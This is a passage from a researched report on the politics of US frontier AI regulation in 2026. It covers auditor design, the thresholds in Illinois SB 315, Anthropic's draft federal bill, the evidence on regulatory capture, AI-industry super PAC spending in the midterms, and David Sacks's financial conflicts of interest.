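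Other critics expect auditors to be too lenient. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors without licences to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome checks. An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports him. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they checked cut their pollution.

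The Gujarat scheme could address both complaints. If a regulator licensed several auditing bodies and assigned them at random, Anthropic could not arrange for its friends to audit a competitor, and no laboratory could choose a lenient auditor.

### What a size threshold changes

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits only of large companies. The state's House of Representatives passed it by 110 votes to 0, Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Like the California and New York laws, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

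The heaviest duties in Illinois's AI safety law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents.

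A threshold like this reverses the effect of a fixed cost. The next table again uses the invented $2 million cost and assumes that only the largest developer has more than $500 million in revenue.

| Developer's yearly budget | Share of budget if the law covers everyone | Share of budget with the revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

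Only the leading companies pay, so the rule gives them no advantage over smaller ones. A company whose revenue grows past $500 million would owe $2 million, but that is at most 0.4% of its revenue and hardly a reason to stay small. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a technology supplier. The law's main costs fall on them. A drawback of the revenue threshold is that a well-funded new laboratory with no sales would escape the audit, however capable its model was.

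A threshold based only on computing power protects small companies less as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Sacks's most specific complaint is about the computing threshold in a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in October 2026. The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Illinois. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that the leading models now take about 10²⁷, so the threshold would cover developers far behind the frontier and burden them most.

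A rough calculation supports him. If an H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $5.6 million. A run of 10²⁶ costs about $56 million, and one of 10²⁷ about $560 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but a developer with $10 million could just about reach Anthropic's threshold and would fall far short of the Illinois one. A bill with the lower threshold would do little harm to start-ups if its expensive duties applied only to companies above a certain revenue.

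Sacks wrote in a post from 17 October that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Amodei says he wants the same. Hot Air quotes his claim that the regulation Anthropic has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". They could settle this part of the dispute by changing the threshold.

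### What companies have asked for

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies might capture it. The experts worried mainly that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it, or steer it toward some goals at the expense of others. Andreessen instead fears strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

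Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Agenda-setting could work the way Andreessen describes if executives persuaded officials to think about extinction instead of competition. Interviews with 17 people can identify ways companies might gain influence, but they can't measure how much influence companies have.

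In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined public comments to see whether companies swamp officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The 2,664 comments came from companies, universities, campaigners and others, and responded to 40 proposed rules or requests for information on AI from US agencies. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The results give little support to the idea that companies capture policy through public comments alone.

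Companies can still influence rules when agencies don't cite their comments. Earlier studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that businesses affect final rules more than other commenters do. One of them, covering 854 federal rules, found that about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Influence through private meetings and draft bills leaves no public comment to count.

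Most of the private lobbying that has become public has aimed at weaker rules. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a document arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. Time magazine published the document in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate to require licences, and reported that the EU had adopted some of the language OpenAI proposed. Mistral, a much smaller French developer, lobbied against the EU's rules for general-purpose models later that year, so leading companies are not the only ones that try to weaken laws.

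California's SB 1047 was the leading companies' best opportunity to get a strict law that would keep competitors out, but most of them opposed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Among other changes made at Anthropic's request, legislators dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the state's power to act before any harm had happened.

The clearest recent case is Anthropic's draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describe the text that Politico obtained. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's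 control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Hashim points out that judges would have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer and the public, but the draft did not tell them to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could have certified themselves, and laboratories could have paid them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim also says the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment.

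Anthropic had its own reasons to fear a strong regulator. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the company would revise the section on state laws (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is a real danger but thinks officials must be able to stop a model before the case is argued in court, because some AI accidents cannot be undone.

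The draft gave two opposite groups of critics reason to be suspicious. It set a low compute threshold, which could burden small developers, and it limited the government's power over the largest ones. A company that wanted protection from both competitors and regulators might well write such a bill, but so might one that worried about catastrophe and had just been harmed by a hostile government.

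### Telling capture from concern

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, warns against inferring capture just because a rule matches an industry's wishes. He and David Moss set out a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry caused the move. By that standard, the changes to SB 1047 look more like capture than SB 53 or SB 315 do, because legislators made them at a company's request and they reduced the state's power over that company. An accuser would still have to show that the original bill served the public better.

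The details of what a company asks for are more informative than its speeches.

| Choice | A company seeking protection would want | A company worried about catastrophe would accept | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Small developers as well | Only those who could cause a catastrophe | OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois revenue threshold, but Anthropic's October draft set a low compute line |
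| Power over its own models | Officials rarely able to stop one | Officials able to act quickly | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic's draft required a court order, but Amodei's November outline would let an agency block a model |
| Lawsuits | Compliance protects it from liability | Liability continues | Amodei would keep liability |
| Auditors | The company picks and pays them | A regulator licenses or assigns them | Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves, but Amodei's outline calls for licences |
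| Before any law passes | No costly change | Some costs borne alone | Anthropic plans a 14-day wait before new models help with AI research, and has delayed its next training run |

Anthropic's later proposals are more consistent with concern about safety than its October draft is. But the company changed its proposals after public criticism, so the change is better evidence of what it will accept under pressure than of what it originally wanted. OpenAI opposed the strictest American bill, which fits Andreessen's theory poorly but does fit the wider definition of capture that includes weakening the law.

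Voluntary sacrifices don't prove sincerity either. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In the same essay, he says job candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and competitors then copy those practices to keep up. A reputation for safety therefore has commercial value, and an executive who cared only about profit might make the same sacrifices to get one. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. That could mean he is less committed than he sounds, or that Anthropic would fall too far behind if it waited longer while its competitors didn't wait at all.

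If Amodei's proposed speed limit bound only the leading companies, smaller ones would have time to catch up, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture. But the leaders could still benefit, because if they all slowed down together, each could spend less on data centres and chips without falling behind the others. Breakthrough Journal mentions the suspicion that this is why executives want a slower pace. An exemption from antitrust law would make such an arrangement easier, so any exemption should cover only safety measures, expire on a fixed date, and leave prices, customers and investment plans under the ordinary ban on collusion.

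## Who pays for the campaigns over AI regulation?

Much of the money on both sides of the American fight over AI rules comes from people and companies that profit from AI. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter limits on campaign spending, counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The total includes money from Anthropic, which wants stricter rules, and from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who want lighter ones.

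Many of these gifts went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some nonprofits can also campaign, and they do not have to name their donors publicly.

### Money against stricter rules

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would put $100 million behind AI-friendly politicians. It has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic one, Think Big. It favours light national rules that would replace stricter state laws.

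Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that together they gave another $25 million in early 2026. This brought their total to $50 million, the sum that the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, says they had pledged. AI was probably not their only concern, because they made $116 million in political donations this election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

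The network said in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of that may only have been pledged, since *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, describes the $140 million as committed. It also says that Brockman gave $25 million but backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

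Donors' names are public, but the names of some firms that make the advertisements are not. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had sent more than 90% of their spending that year, over $10 million, to two Delaware companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that the two companies were registered on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) accuses the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, of running influencer advertisements on TikTok and Instagram without disclosing who was behind them. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the big technology companies, but it was relaying an investigation by WIRED magazine.

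Meta concentrated on state elections. It put $65 million into its own political committees, which supported AI-friendly candidates from both parties. During the summer it took back $25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, citing The New York Times. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has relied more on direct lobbying, chiefly over exports. In 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China, and Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and contributed to his White House ballroom. Its effort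 to sell China better chips conflicts with an argument many opponents of AI regulation use, that the United States must stay ahead of China.

### Money for stricter rules

The main group on the other side is Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the group's aims, including more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips, and no override of state laws without a strong federal standard. The group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

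Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the group's money to Anthropic, but that seems too high. The group had raised more than $80 million before the July gift, so Anthropic's share would be about 40% at most.

Anthropic (2026) says that Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. But the group could pay for its research and public education with Anthropic's money and save other donors' money for elections.

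Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports regulation, Baeza Garcia reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Anthropic employees can each give up to $5,000 a year to AnthroPAC, a committee that supports candidates from both parties. Days before the election, the company itself gave $900,000 to Democratic Party committees and voter-turnout efforts in California, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). The condition on the Public First gifts did not apply to this money.

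| Date | Who paid | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| January to March 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| By September 2026 | Greg Brockman | $25 million, with a second $25 million cancelled | Leading the Future |
| 2025 and 2026 | Meta | $65 million, less $25 million in refunds | Meta's own state committees |
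| February 2026 | Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action |
| By July 2026 | Dario Amodei | $1 million | A super PAC that supports regulation |
| Days before 3 November 2026 | Anthropic | $900,000 | California Democratic committees and turnout efforts |

Philanthropists have paid for research and advocacy on AI safety for much longer. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grantees include the Center for AI Safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million. American charities may not campaign for or against candidates, so this money affects elections only indirectly, by supporting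 the researchers and campaigners whom legislators consult.

Some of these philanthropists also have financial ties to AI. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who has funded AI safety work for years, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz joined it. Moskovitz has since reportedly moved his shares into a nonprofit. All of Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so a rise in the company's value could bring much more money to AI safety causes.

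### What happened in the races

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, in which Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher.

After the primary, OpenAI employees pressured Brockman, and Public First Action said its fundraising surged because of the backlash. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

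Both networks then largely stayed out of close races. Analysing FEC records a few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The most visible exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

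| Contest | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House, New York, Democratic primary | $15 million for Alex Bores, $8 million against | Bores lost |
| Senate, South Carolina | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| House, California | $3 million to a committee for Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| House, North Carolina, Democratic primary | More than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
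| House, Montana | More than $500,000 for Aaron Flint, more than $1 million against | Flint lost |
| Governor, Florida | More than $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won |

Leading the Future and its allies provided the money for Graham, Flint and Donalds, and Public First provided the money for Wiener and Foushee. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to oppose the industry's groups, paid for the campaign against Flint.

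Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the whole election, and 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The winners included Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's law on automated discrimination.

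### Did the money matter?

The two groups' success rates are a poor measure of their influence. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Public First spent on less certain races, so a lower success rate does not mean that its money had less effect.

The defeats are equally hard to interpret. Brad Carson, a cofounder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans lost across the country that night, including in Texas, and Graham might have lost without any AI money. Democrats in several states did campaign against data centres. In exit polls, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their decision.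 Neither figure is good evidence of a mandate for frontier safety rules, because a voter who dislikes a data centre for its noise or its effect on electricity prices may have no opinion about those rules.

In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns, such as mail, phone calls and canvassing, changed almost no votes on average in American general elections but had more effect in primaries, where voters cannot simply follow their party. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The experiments make it plausible that $8 million hurt Bores, but nobody can say what would have happened without it, or without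 the $15 million on his side.

Winning candidates do not always do what their supporters hoped. Donalds backed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Others are closer to the network's position, but donors usually pick candidates who already agree with them, so a favourable vote in 2027 would not show that the money caused it.

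The spending may have its largest effect by keeping bills from passing. A few legislators can stop a bill, because it has to get through both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from AI safety altogether. A legislator who quietly drops a bill for that reason leaves no record, so the theory is hard to confirm or refute. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects the opposite, because members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money.

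Both networks plan to continue. *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), a Russian report on a Public First memo, says the group wants to make AI a leading issue in 2028, from the presidential race down to state legislatures. Leading the Future still had $30 million after the election.

### What each side stands to gain

A venture capital firm typically keeps about a fifth of its funds' profits, and a few huge successes usually provide most of them. Anything that limits how large an AI company can become, or delays its products, therefore costs the firm a great deal. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many AI companies, including OpenAI. A rule that binds only the largest developers would reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI but might help the smaller companies it has invested in. It has a much clearer financial interest in defeating a pause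 or a broad licensing system.

Developers of open models have the most to lose from duties to monitor every user or shut down every copy. Meta, which has released open models, spent money on elections in Texas, where it is also building three data centres. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes this spending.

Nvidia earns money whichever AI company wins, as long as the companies keep buying its chips. A pause in AI development would cut demand for them, and export controls reduce its sales abroad. Anthropic supports export controls and also has a commercial interest in them, because they handicap its Chinese competitors. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the success of a company it disagrees with about export controls.

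Palantir sells AI systems to companies and government agencies, including military ones. It does not train frontier models, so the state safety laws barely apply to it. It would lose if a regulator withdrew a model that its products use, and it gains when governments buy more military AI. Peter Thiel chairs its board, and Founders Fund, a venture firm he cofounded, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These interests give him reasons to oppose a halt to AI development. But a world government that monitored everyone would need software much like Palantir's, so his warnings about surveillance are not an obvious way to enrich himself.

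Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, the Campaign Legal Center notes, and both are preparing to sell shares on a stock exchange. A listing would make it easier for founders and employees to turn their wealth into cash, and would give the founders a strong reason to avoid anything that lowers the price just beforehand. It could also change which rules the companies prefer. An executive of a listed company has to explain lost revenue to shareholders if the company slows AI development voluntarily, but not if a law slows its competitors too. Amodei could therefore want a legal limit on pace for safety reasons and also find it commercially convenient, though a strict law that reduced growth could still lower Anthropic's value.

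### David Sacks's holdings

David Sacks advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he cofounded. In late 2025 the New York Times examined his finances and concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, as Fortune (2025) recounts. The newspaper counted 438 holdings in software and hardware companies that market themselves as AI businesses, according to Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work*, though not all of them are really AI companies. The report also covered his efforts to loosen restrictions on chip exports and his role in a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks*.

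American law normally forbids officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, but the White House gave Sacks waivers. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that amounted to a pardon in advance. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) quotes her and reports that Sacks helped shape Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, an order many technology investors had wanted.

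Sacks denied that he had profited. He said the Times had "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline", and that selling hundreds of millions of dollars of investments had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. His defence has some independent support. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. He had also sold his shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI.

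Sacks's sales reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. Someone can lose money overall by taking a government post and still gain from a particular decision made there. But the list of holdings does not show that he chose any policy to benefit an investment. Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. When he attacked Anthropic's draft bill that October, he had an official advisory role and a possible stake in the companies the bill would affect.

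### What an interest proves

A financial interest makes a person's word weaker evidence. Suppose that experts with no stake would call a law harmful 80% of the time if it were harmful, and 20% of the time if it were not. Investors who would lose money under the law might call it harmful 95% of the time if it were, and 80% of the time if it were not. A listener who starts at even odds should be 80% confident that the law is harmful after hearing an expert say so, but only 54% confident after hearing an investor say so. If the investors would call the law harmful whatever the truth, the listener learns nothing and stays at 50%. The stake alone is never a reason to go below 50%, though people assume it is when they dismiss a claim because of who made it.

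The numbers are invented, and the calculation applies only when listeners have to take someone's word. An argument that others can check is as strong as its premises, whoever makes it. Anyone can look up chip prices and test Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's proposed threshold would burden small developers, and his investments don't affect the answer. Only Anthropic's staff and the evaluators it gives access to can see what its unreleased models do, so its warnings about them need confirmation from outsiders, as do Meta's assurances about its own models.

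Steve Bannon, who wants a pause on superintelligence, told NPR, the American public radio network, that Sacks's conflicts of interest were not his main complaint. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he said. Sacks could answer that criticism with evidence about risk, but such evidence would not answer a charge of bad motives.

Money can also affect which arguments people hear. If investors pay for thousands of advertisements about the race with China, repetition may make that argument more convincing to voters without making it any stronger. A careful listener therefore looks for people who would hold the same view without the money, and all the main positions have some.

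| Position | Someone with a stake | Someone with no evident stake |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and campaigners overstate the evidence for catastrophe | David Sacks | Arvind Narayanan, computer scientist |
| A country that slows down alone can raise the danger for everyone | Marc Andreessen | Gan, economist |
| Worldwide control could end in permanent tyranny | Peter Thiel | Bryan Caplan, economist |
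| Restricting access to AI concentrates power in a few companies | Marc Andreessen | Sayash Kapoor, computer scientist |
| Developers of frontier AI need binding safety rules | Dario Amodei | Geoffrey Hinton, retired from Google |
| Laboratories should pause for a time | Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter as he was starting xAI | Stuart Russell, computer scientist |

Few of these people publish their finances, so "no evident stake" means only that no stake is publicly known. Academics also have reputations to protect, and Narayanan and Kapoor sell a book that is sceptical of AI. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, depends on donors who worry about AI. These interests are much smaller than a share in a trillion-dollar company, but they are also a reason to check an academic's reasoning.

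The timing of a financial stake also matters. Leopold Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that bets on AI, which would profit if governments accepted his argument that faster growth can reduce existential risk. But he made the argument as a young economist, several years before he started the fund, and he developed it with Philip Trammell, an academic economist. The prospect of profit from the fund therefore cannot explain the argument's origin, although it may affect how hard Aschenbrenner now looks for flaws in it.
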